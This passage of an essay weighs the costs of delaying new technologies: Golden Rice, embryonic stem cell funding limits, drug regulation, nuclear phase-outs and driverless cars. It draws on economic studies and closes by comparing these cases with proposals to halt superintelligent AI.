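The body makes vitamin A from beta carotene, an orange pigment found in many plants. Rice plants produce beta carotene in their leaves but not in the grain, so a child who eats little except white rice gets almost none. In the 1990s Ingo Potrykus in Zurich and Peter Beyer in Freiburg, with support from the Rockefeller Foundation, added genes that make the grain produce the pigment, turning it yellow. They first succeeded in 1999, according to *Golden Rice*, an encyclopedia entry from Arizona State University.

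*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that more than 125 million children under five lack vitamin A. Between 250,000 and 500,000 children go blind from the deficiency each year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The deficiency also weakens the immune system, which makes common childhood infections more dangerous.

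The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) in the Philippines, which took over much of the breeding, wanted Golden Rice to supply 30% to 50% of the vitamin A that young children and pregnant or breastfeeding women need, according to *Golden Rice*, an article from the Genetic Literacy Project, a group that favours genetically modified crops. Vitamin capsules and a more varied diet would supply the rest. Greenpeace opposed the rice, arguing that cheaper remedies existed and that the industry was using it to help introduce other modified crops.

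### How the economists reached 1.4 million

Wesseler and Zilberman estimated how much India had lost because its farmers did not start growing Golden Rice in 2002. They measured the loss in disability-adjusted life years, which are years of healthy life lost to death or illness. Earlier research had found that India lost about 2.3 million of these a year to vitamin A deficiency. Wesseler and Zilberman used that research's pessimistic forecast, in which the rice would save about 204,000 a year, or roughly 9%, and compared two starting dates.

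1. If India introduced the rice in 2002 and kept growing it, it would save 5.57 million life years. This total discounts later years by 3% a year.
2. If India introduced it in 2012, it would save 4.14 million, discounted to the same date.
3. The difference is about 1.4 million life years.

Without discounting, the loss is about 2 million. Farmers would have adopted the seed gradually, so part of the loss would fall after 2012, although Wesseler and Zilberman describe all of it as a loss over the past decade.

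This measures the loss from a ten-year delay if the rice worked as forecast, whatever caused the delay. To connect the loss to opponents of the rice, Wesseler and Zilberman used option value. They valued a healthy year at $500, which made an immediate introduction worth about $2.76 billion after some $20 million in costs. Since India had not approved the rice, they inferred that its government feared some further cost. They assumed that the government expected to wait about ten years to learn whether its fears were justified, with an even chance either way. On these assumptions, waiting was worth about $1.07 billion. The government would therefore wait only if it feared a cost of at least the difference, $1.7 billion, or about $199 million a year. Wesseler and Zilberman treat this sum as a sign of the opposition's economic power.

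But Wesseler and Zilberman had no direct evidence of what Indian officials feared. Their calculation would have produced the same $1.7 billion if the officials had simply lost the application. It also assumes that a finished crop was ready to approve. They say that people expected the first commercial varieties by 2002 and that regulation was the main obstacle.

Others used the estimate to assign blame. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* cited the loss of 1,424,000 life years and argued that the rice had been ready except for regulatory approval. In a 2016 open letter, Support Precision Agriculture's *Laureates Letter Supporting Precision Agriculture (GMOs)*, a group of Nobel laureates urged governments to reject Greenpeace's campaign and asked how many poor people had to die before the world considered this a "crime against humanity".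 By that December, 123 laureates had signed, according to Support Precision Agriculture's *How have people responded to our Letter to Greenpeace?*.

The laureates' charge resembles Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder. Leaving aside whether blocking a benefit is as bad as killing, the charge can be true only if Golden Rice would have saved those people and Greenpeace stopped it. In *Golden Rice*, a reply to critics published the same year, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) stood by their main conclusion but blamed "misguided regulations" for the lost years of health.

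### Was the rice ready?

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and his co-author Dominic Glover think the breeders' own difficulties caused most of the delay. In The Conversation's *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe*, they call it "silly" to say that the rice was basically ready in 2002. The prototype contained far too little beta carotene and was a variety that farmers in the affected regions would not have grown. Scientists at Syngenta solved the first problem by 2005 with a new set of genes.

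Breeders then had to put those genes into a plant without damaging it. They inserted the genes into many plants, chose the most promising result and crossed it with two popular lowland varieties. Field trials showed that the new genes had disrupted others and that the plants yielded less, so the breeders had to switch to a different insertion. The World Economic Forum's *What's stopping genetically modified golden rice from feeding the world?* (2016) still reported trouble matching the yields of ordinary rice. By 2017, Stone and Glover write, trials showed that the new version grew adequately.

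If they are right, India could not have saved 1.4 million life years by approving the rice in 2002, because no farmer would have had a good reason to plant it until the breeders had finished.

Supporters of the rice can reply that regulation slowed the breeding too. Wesseler and Zilberman point out that regulators preferred that developers remove certain marker genes, which is slow, although researchers had found no danger in them. Regulators also assess each insertion separately, so switching from one to another is expensive. In August 2013, protesters tore up a trial plot in the Philippines. Regulators and opponents therefore caused some of the delay that Stone and Glover attribute to breeding, but nobody has shown how much.

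### Would it have saved the children?

Much of the optimism about Golden Rice rested on a 2012 study of Chinese children aged six to eight, in which Tang and colleagues reported that the rice supplied vitamin A about as well as pure beta carotene in oil. By their figures, 60 grams of the rice a day would provide about 60% of the recommended intake. The journal retracted the study in 2015 because the researchers could not show that they had obtained proper consent. They had not clearly told the parents that the rice was genetically modified.

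That is an ethical failure and does not show that the measurements were wrong. But it is awkward for anyone who accuses campaigners of imposing a loss on children without asking, because the researchers could easily have asked their small group of families.

The study also did not settle the main medical question, which was whether eating the rice every day would help people with a vitamin A deficiency. IRRI's own scientists wrote in 2013 that nobody had yet determined this. The children in the study ate balanced meals that included fat, which the body needs to absorb beta carotene. Stone and Glover observe that children who lack vitamin A rarely eat much fat and often have gut parasites that make it harder to convert beta carotene into the vitamin.

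WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020) reports Stone and Glover's finding that most families at risk of vitamin A deficiency cannot grow Golden Rice themselves. Many own no land. In the Philippines, deficiency was highest in a mountain province where farmers are unlikely to plant lowland rice, and in a part of Manila with no rice fields. These families would have to buy Golden Rice from commercial farmers, who had already switched to newer varieties than the ones given the added genes. Some farmers might grow it for a higher price, but very poor customers would be unlikely to pay it.

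Vitamin A capsules are the obvious alternative to Golden Rice. The Philippines halved its rate of childhood vitamin A deficiency with conventional nutrition programmes. Wesseler and Zilberman reply that capsules and fortified foods have existed for many years without solving the problem. They estimate that Golden Rice would save a healthy year of life in India for $3 to $19, much less than other approaches. Capsules also need reliable funding every year, whereas farmers can keep growing Golden Rice.

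Even the number of deaths that vitamin A prevents is uncertain. Wesseler and Zilberman used a 2006 estimate that vitamin A deficiency kills about 71,600 Indian children a year. In 2013 Awasthi and colleagues published a trial of vitamin A capsules among about a million young children in northern India. Deaths fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance, but earlier, smaller trials had found much larger benefits. If giving children the vitamin directly saves fewer lives than researchers expected, a rice that supplies part of it probably would too.

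The figure of 1.4 million is therefore a forecast of what the rice would have done, and several of its assumptions are doubtful. It could still be too low, since it is based on a pessimistic scenario and leaves out some health effects, such as stunted growth.

### Approved and then forbidden

The Philippine Rice Research Institute applied for field trials of Golden Rice in February 2017, and regulators declared the rice safe to eat in December 2019. In July 2021 they allowed farmers to grow it commercially. No other country had done so, according to The Star's *Philippines approves commercial use of genetically engineered rice* (2021).

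In October 2022 Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and other petitioners asked the Supreme Court to intervene. It referred the case to the Philippine Court of Appeals, which revoked the permit in *CA-G.R. SP No. 00038* (2024). One ground was procedural. The rules required the committee overseeing safety at each trial site to include a local elected official. The committee for one site had no such member when PhilRice applied, and gained one only after regulators issued the trial permit. The judges held that this invalidated both the trial permit and the commercial permit that depended on it. They agreed with the petitioners that the requirement gave the public a chance to take part.

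The judges also relied on the precautionary principle, which they said courts must apply where full scientific certainty about environmental effects is lacking. They ordered PhilRice to stop until the government submitted proof of safety and compliance with the law. This requirement is close to the strong version of the principle that Sunstein criticises.

At first the order also froze new applications for any genetically modified organism. The judges later withdrew that part over due process concerns but upheld the rest, the Inquirer reported. PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision. In December 2025 the ban was still in force while the Supreme Court reviewed it, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

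The Philippines still allows other modified crops. Its farmers grow modified maize on 741,000 hectares. In April 2026 regulators approved another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) by ISAAA, which promotes agricultural biotechnology.

The table shows what mainly stood between Golden Rice and Philippine children at each stage.

| Period | State of the rice | Main obstacle |
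|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | Too little beta carotene | Unsolved science |
| 2005–2017 | Enough beta carotene, but poor yields | Breeding, partly slowed by regulation and protest |
| 2017–2021 | Grows adequately | Safety review, which opponents contested |
| 2021–April 2024 | Legal to grow | Seed supply, demand and a pending lawsuit |
| Since April 2024 | Illegal to grow commercially | The court order that opponents won |

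The case against opponents is strongest for the last period, which began a decade after Wesseler and Zilberman published their estimate. Greenpeace and its allies persuaded a court to stop a crop that regulators had approved. An older study put the net benefit of Golden Rice to the Philippines at between $16 million and $88 million a year. If that estimate is right and the rice would have immediately reached everyone who needed it, the order has so far cost the country between about $40 million and $230 million. But nobody has measured whether the rice would have helped that many people.

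### The limit on stem cell funding

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can turn into any kind of cell in the body. Scientists hoped to use them to grow replacements for the cells that patients lose in diseases such as diabetes and Parkinson's. James Thomson, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin, first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Removing the cells normally destroys the embryo, which many people regard as killing a human being.

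On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support human embryonic stem cell research only on *lines* (self-renewing cultures of cells) that already existed. The administration said that more than 60 lines qualified, but only about 20 ever became available to researchers. The policy did not make any research illegal, and companies, charities and states could still pay scientists to create and study new lines. But a laboratory that did both kinds of research had to keep the federally funded work separate from the rest, sometimes with separate microscopes.

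Whether Bush restricted the research depends on what his policy is compared with. The federal government had never paid for work on human embryonic stem cells before, so the policy increased its spending. But the previous administration had drawn up rules that would have allowed funding for research on newer lines too, and the policy was a cut compared with that plan.

Stem cell research became an issue in the 2004 presidential election. At the Democratic convention Ron Reagan, whose father had been a Republican president, asked the audience to imagine learning in ten years or so that they had Parkinson's disease. A doctor would take a few of their skin cells, use them to make stem cells, and grow replacements for the brain cells they had lost. In October, just after the paralysed actor Christopher Reeve died, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, John Edwards, told a crowd that if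 John Kerry became president, people like Reeve would get out of their wheelchairs and walk again.

Campaigners tended to count everyone who had a disease that stem cells might one day treat. Far fewer people would be deprived of a treatment by the limit on federal funding, and no president could guarantee that the research would work.

### What the limit did to American research

The effect on science is easier to measure than the effect on patients. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), the economists Furman, Murray and Stern counted later papers that cited the important early work on human embryonic stem cells, as a sign of how many scientists were building on that work. They then compared the change in American output after 2001 with the changes abroad and in research that the policy did not affect.

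Suppose that American and foreign laboratories each published 100 such papers a year before the limit. Foreign output then doubles to 200, while American output rises only to 125. If the Americans would otherwise have kept pace, their output is 75 papers, or 37.5%, lower than it would have been. Someone who counted only American papers would see an increase and miss this loss.

Furman, Murray and Stern found that American research fell 35% to 40% below the level they would have expected. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the gap narrowed afterwards. Scientists at elite American universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners led the recovery. Researchers without rich employers or foreign partners found it harder to get around the limit.

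If the shortfall lasted from August 2001 until the end of 2003, American laboratories lost about eleven months' worth of research. The world lost less, because laboratories in Britain, Israel, Singapore and elsewhere carried on. The eleven-month figure is rough, and citations are an imperfect measure of progress, since a missing paper might have contained nothing useful to patients or the one method that everybody needed.

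Private and state money partly replaced the federal funds. In 2004 a team under Douglas Melton, a Harvard biologist with a diabetic son, announced 17 new stem cell lines made with private money. That November Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research, far more than the federal government was spending on embryonic stem cells. Lawsuits by opponents held up most of the borrowing until 2007.

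In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka in Kyoto found a way to make cells very like embryonic stem cells without using embryos, by adding four genes to ordinary mouse cells. The next year Yamanaka's group and Thomson's both did the same with human cells. Opponents of embryo research could say that patience had paid off, although embryo research had helped to make the new method possible. Yamanaka had found the four genes by testing 24 candidates, most of which he chose because they were important in embryonic stem cells. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

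### Cures after twenty years

Geron was the first company to test embryonic stem cells in patients, treating people with spinal injuries like Reeve's. It began in 2010, after Obama had lifted the limit. When it stopped about a year later to save money, none of the patients had regained the ability to walk.

Research on diabetes has gone much better. In June 2025 the drug company Vertex reported results for a treatment that grew out of Melton's work, in which doctors infuse insulin-producing cells made from stem cells. A year after the full dose, 10 of 12 patients with severe type 1 diabetes no longer needed to inject insulin. Patients have to take drugs that stop the body from rejecting the new cells, and these drugs make infections more dangerous. Two of the 14 people in the trial died, one from an infection.

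*Nature* published two small trials of stem cell treatments for Parkinson's disease in April 2025. Tabar and colleagues put nerve cells made from embryonic stem cells into the brains of 12 patients. After 18 months, those given the higher dose had improved by an average of 23 points on a 132-point scale of movement problems. Sawamoto and colleagues in Kyoto used reprogrammed adult cells, and four of the six patients whose movement they assessed improved when tested off their usual medicine. Neither trial had a placebo group, and Parkinson's patients often improve on a placebo. Early in 2026 Japan conditionally approved the Kyoto treatment, so its maker can sell it while collecting more evidence.

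Ron Reagan was right that stem cells might treat Parkinson's, but about ten years too optimistic. The limit probably explains only a small part of those ten years. It lasted less than eight years and set American laboratories back by perhaps eleven months, while scientists needed much longer to learn how to make the right cells, keep them from forming tumours and produce enough of them. Even so, if the diabetes treatment works for many people, a delay of a few months will have mattered to some of them.

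### How much delay to blame on opponents

The accusation against opponents of Golden Rice counts the delay from 2002, which is much the same mistake as blaming regulators for the years scientists spent developing a treatment. If scientists finish a treatment in 2017 and regulators approve it in 2021, quicker approval could have saved at most four years, because patients had nothing to use before 2017. Counting from the first prototype in 2000 would blame the regulators for 21 years.

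The opposite mistake is to excuse opponents because something else also held up the crop. If a crop faces both a legal ban and a shortage of seed, removing only one of them does nothing, so the people responsible for each could blame the other. The ban may also help cause the shortage, since a company has little reason to produce seed that farmers cannot legally plant. A fair account must estimate what seed companies and breeders would have done without the ban, which is much harder than counting the years of delay.

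The same difficulties would arise with AI. If a treaty stopped more capable models in 2027 and cures for dementia arrived in 2050, the treaty could not be blamed for every death from dementia in between, because finding the right target, running clinical trials and building factories would have taken some of those years anyway. To estimate the treaty's share, researchers would need a comparison like Furman, Murray and Stern's, with countries or fields that the treaty did not affect. A worldwide ban on large general models would leave no country for comparison, but researchers could still compare medical research that relied heavily on such models with research that did not.

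American biologists could turn to private donors, Californian taxpayers or colleagues in Britain because Bush had limited only federal funding for stem cell research. If one country stopped funding advanced AI, developers would probably respond in much the same way. A worldwide treaty would close those routes, so the quick recovery of stem cell research is a poor guide to how much such a treaty would delay AI.

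These cases are also of little help in deciding how much delay to accept to avoid an AI catastrophe. Opponents of Golden Rice feared that it might harm consumers or spread its genes to other rice. A bad cell transplant could kill the patient who had agreed to it. For those who objected to destroying embryos, the harm was certain and serious, but it did not threaten the rest of humanity. If Greenpeace was wrong about Golden Rice, children went without a possible source of vitamin A for no good reason. That would be a serious charge against Greenpeace, but it would not be evidence of how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone.

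## Drug approval, nuclear power and driverless cars

Golden Rice never reached enough children for anyone to measure how many lives it would have saved. Researchers have had more data on medicines, power stations and cars, and have used it to estimate the harm caused by caution in those fields.

### Two ways to be wrong about a drug

A drug regulator can approve a drug that is useless or harmful, which statisticians call a Type I error, or reject a drug that works, a Type II error. In a trial of a given size, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A regulator could avoid every Type I error by rejecting all drugs, including those that work. Larger trials reduce both errors, but they take longer, so patients wait longer for treatment.

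The victims of a bad drug are much easier to find than the victims of a delayed one. If a pill damages people's livers, doctors can trace the damage to the pill, and the patients can testify about it. If a good pill arrives five years late, the people who die in those years seem to have died of their disease, and their families may never hear of the pill. In the 1970s the head of the FDA said the agency could not find one congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, as Seidman reports in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). Hearings to criticise an approval were so common that the agency hadn't tried to count them.

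Thalidomide, the best-known bad drug, was a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries gave to pregnant women around 1960. About 10,000 babies were born with missing or deformed limbs. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, held up its approval because she thought the testing was inadequate, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. But doctors could still hand it out as an experimental drug, and about 20,000 Americans took it. At least 624 of them were pregnant, and ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken the experimental tablets. Doctors had no legal duty to tell these patients that the drug was experimental.

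Congress responded in 1962 with a law that made companies prove new drugs were effective as well as safe. Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes two drug researchers who think the new rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market. According to an extract in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, the law did more damage than the drug because companies developed fewer useful medicines. Testing whether thalidomide worked as a sedative would not have revealed the danger. But the law also tightened the rules for experiments on people, and the ten American babies were harmed through such experiments.

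An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on sale if it cured leukaemia. In 2006 the agency approved it for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict rules to prevent pregnancy.

### What the 1962 law cost

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman used the relationship between demand growth and new drugs before the 1962 law to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without it. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), he estimated that companies would have introduced 41 a year instead of 16. The number of new drugs also fell by 54% relative to Britain.

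Patients lost nothing if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors fooled by a new drug would prescribe less of it once they knew better. But demand for new drugs changed little in their first four years on the market, so he concluded that few had been useless. He estimated that the law saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs and cost them $350 million to $450 million, mostly because they had fewer drugs and less information about them. The net loss was like a tax of 5% to 10% on every prescription.

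That estimate is in dollars, not lives. Peltzman was more tentative about safety but suggested that Americans would probably be better off with a higher risk of disasters like thalidomide if major treatments arrived sooner. Seidman calls this part of the analysis highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented or how many major treatments it had delayed.

At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and that the number of important ones had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman had already allowed for the earlier fall and thought the officials' list of important drugs was subjective. Senator Gaylord Nelson told him to name one significant drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman refused, because he was not a pharmacologist and many of the drugs he had in mind had never existed.

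His use of sales figures is easier to criticise. Seidman points out that doctors learn little from experience without controlled experiments. Doctors bled their patients for centuries without losing faith in the treatment, so steady demand is poor evidence that a drug works.

The pharmacologist William Wardell compared individual medicines introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971 and judged that most of those he examined should have been available to Americans. He concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being more cautious. Officials took this evidence more seriously. The FDA had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, largely because one sceptical official could block them, and it had begun to remove such bottlenecks. By 1974 Wardell was telling senators that the agency had improved markedly.

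One of the missing heart drugs was practolol, which Peltzman had also mentioned. It turned out to damage some British patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Its absence from the American market may have led to some deaths but may also have saved some people's sight.

### A different standard for each disease

Regulators normally want trial results so good that a useless drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of matching them. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what this threshold should be for 25 deadly diseases.

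They gave each error a cost per patient, on a scale from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Approving a useless drug costs 0.07, their estimate of the harm from side effects. Rejecting a good one costs as much as the disease does, which is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. If a drug is as likely to work as not, the best cut-off for its score in the trial is

cut-off = d/2 − ln(R)/d

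- d is the average score of a drug that works, which rises with the number of patients in the trial.
- R is the cost of rejecting a good drug divided by the cost of approving a useless one.

For pancreatic cancer, R is about 10 and d is 2.83 at the recommended trial size. The cut-off is then 1.42 − 0.82 = 0.60, which a useless drug would beat by luck about 27% of the time (27.9% without rounding). For prostate cancer, R is about 0.7 and d is 4.34, so the cut-off rises to 2.25, which a useless drug would beat only 1.2% of the time. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the best threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. A regulator that uses 2.5% for every disease is therefore far too strict about pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax about prostate cancer.

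The results depend heavily on the assumption that a drug has even odds of working. If 60% of drugs for pancreatic cancer worked instead of 50%, the best threshold would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. By the FDA's figures, only 25% to 30% of drugs pass the last phase of trials, so the true odds are probably worse than even and the threshold should be stricter. Montazerhodjat and Lo also assume that every drug's side effects are equally harmful, although a new chemotherapy is likely to do more harm than a new antacid.

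While people wait for approval, they may turn to something worse. Mulligan argues that Americans who were waiting for Covid vaccines used remedies outside the FDA's control that might have been unsafe or useless. Japan and Germany similarly replaced nuclear power mostly with fossil fuel.

### After Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and over the next few years Japan shut down all its reactors. Power companies burned imported fuel instead and raised their prices, by up to 38% in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi found that people used less electricity as a result and that more of them died in very cold weather.

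Neidell and his colleagues compared regions where electricity prices had risen by different amounts because some had relied on nuclear power much more than others. If cold days became deadlier where prices had risen most, higher prices were a likely cause. They estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which have 28% of Japan's population. At the same rate, the national total would be about 4,600. The evacuation around the plant led to an estimated 1,232 deaths, and radiation killed hardly anyone.

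The government also urged people to save electricity after the disaster. If people responded more to these appeals in the regions where prices rose most, the estimate includes some deaths caused by the appeals rather than by prices. The comparison with the evacuation is also weaker evidence against the closures than it seems, because closing reactors could not undo an accident that had already happened. The right comparison is with the accidents that the closures might have prevented.

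Germany closed ten of its 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017. To estimate the effects, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a computer model on hourly records to predict how much electricity each power station would produce, given demand, weather and fuel prices. They then ran the model with and without the closures. In the simulation, coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

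An earlier version of Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's study put the cost of Germany's nuclear phaseout at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution. The phaseout caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The published version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. Deschenes (2022) writes in *Out of phase* that the effects lasted until at least 2019, even though Germany was building wind and solar power quickly.

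Renuart and Li (2024), in *Environmental impact of 2011 Germany's nuclear shutdown*, used a different method to study emissions, comparing Germany with a weighted average of several other European countries. They also found that the closures had harmed the environment. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, puts the deaths at 24,000 by March 2026. That is about 1,600 a year, nearly 50% more than the economists' first estimate.

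The number of deaths attributed to Germany's 2011 decision depends on which earlier policy it is compared with. A previous government had already planned to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the newer ones, then largely returned to the original plan after Fukushima. The decision looks much deadlier when compared with the extension than with the original plan.

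The closures also removed some risk of a German accident. If a major accident would cost €500 billion, the closures would have to prevent a 0.6% to 1.6% chance of one each year to be worth €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The world has had two accidents near that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation. At that rate, ten reactors would have about a 0.1% chance of one each year. On these numbers the closures were a mistake, and Jarvis and colleagues likewise conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger to think otherwise.

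Yet 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out in a 2015 survey. If a majority can consent for everyone, this policy had consent, but the economists estimate that it caused about a thousand deaths a year.

### Waiting for better cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They varied their assumptions about how quickly people would adopt the cars and how fast the cars would improve, then estimated the deaths on American roads in each case.

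Over the first years, the permissive rule saved more lives in nearly every case, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. Over several decades it saved more in every case, and the difference could exceed half a million. Suppose that 40,000 people die on American roads each year and that driverless cars do a quarter of the driving. Cars that are 10% safer would save 1,000 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save 9,000. In the model, cars improve partly through use, so waiting for the safer cars tends to delay them. Waiting would be worthwhile if it brought them sooner.

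The model's conclusion nearly follows from its assumptions that the cars are safer than human drivers from the first day and that each mistake kills only a few people. The model is also less convincing if early crashes turn the public against the technology. In October 2023 a driverless car from the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the next year.

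Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, now has a driving record to compare with the model. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If deaths fell by as much, the cars would already meet RAND's 75% standard, though not its 90% one. But this is the company's own analysis, and it covers too few miles to show yet whether deaths fell that much. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so they would cause only about three deaths over that distance.

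On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that by the end of the month the company had issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it could not yet fix.

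A one-year ban would be unlikely to cause a death directly, even if Waymo's cars never killed anyone. If a tenth of Waymo's rides would have included ten miles of freeway, the ban affects about 26 million miles a year. Human drivers would kill roughly one person every four years at that mileage. The ban could lead to many more deaths if it slowed the spread of safer cars for years, but California can lift it as soon as Waymo shows that its cars obey road closures.

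### How far these cases resemble advanced AI

| | New drugs | Nuclear power | Driverless cars | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone demonstrated the benefit? | For some, in trials or abroad | Yes, over decades | Fewer injuries on city streets | No |
| Can people correct a mistaken approval? | Yes, by withdrawing the drug | Partly, but an accident can make land unusable | Yes, with repairs or a ban | Perhaps not |
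| Who bears the risk of going ahead? | Mostly the patients who take them | People near the plant or downwind | Passengers and others on the road | Everyone |
| Can people opt out of that risk? | Yes | Only by moving away | Passengers can, pedestrians can't | No |

German reactors were already producing electricity without smoke when the government closed them. Switching off the AI that helps radiologists find breast cancer would be a similar mistake. Nobody has a superintelligent system that cures anything, so the harm from a ban on building one is much less certain, which weakens the argument against delay. But a ban could still do harm. Companies never developed the drugs missing from Peltzman's count, so those drugs had never shown any benefit either, yet some would surely have saved lives.

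People could learn from mistakes with all three technologies. Britain withdrew practolol, and engineers can repair a car's software after it drives into a construction site. A regulator can therefore risk approving a promising drug, but nobody can take the same kind of risk with a system that might take control of the world, which favours caution about AI.

But a halt can be hard to reverse too. Japan kept many of its reactors and has restarted more than a dozen. Germany closed its last three in 2023 and has been dismantling its plants, so most of them could no longer be restarted if the government changed its mind. Governments that halted AI could keep the halt reversible by preserving the computers, the expertise and the safety research.

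A threshold of nearly 28% is reasonable for pancreatic cancer because the people who might take a useless drug are the ones who would otherwise die. Superintelligence would put healthy people at the same risk as the dying, so the calculation for one disease doesn't show how much risk to accept for the whole world. That difference also favours caution. But the German closures show that stopping a technology can harm bystanders too, because the coal smoke harmed people who had nothing to do with nuclear power. A halt to AI could do the same if it drove development into secret projects with worse safeguards.

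Germans couldn't opt out of the coal smoke that followed the nuclear phase-out, and a patient might be unable to opt out of a worldwide AI ban. People can therefore object to caution, as well as to new technology, because they can't opt out, though the objection counts for more when the danger is extinction. Pedestrians can't opt out of sharing the streets with Waymo's cars either, but they have little reason to object if those cars are less likely to hit them than human drivers are. AI companies could make a similar argument about consent if they could show that superintelligence made everyone safer. But Waymo gathered its evidence over 270 million miles in cars that could kill only a few people at a time, and nobody has found a comparably safe way to test superintelligence.
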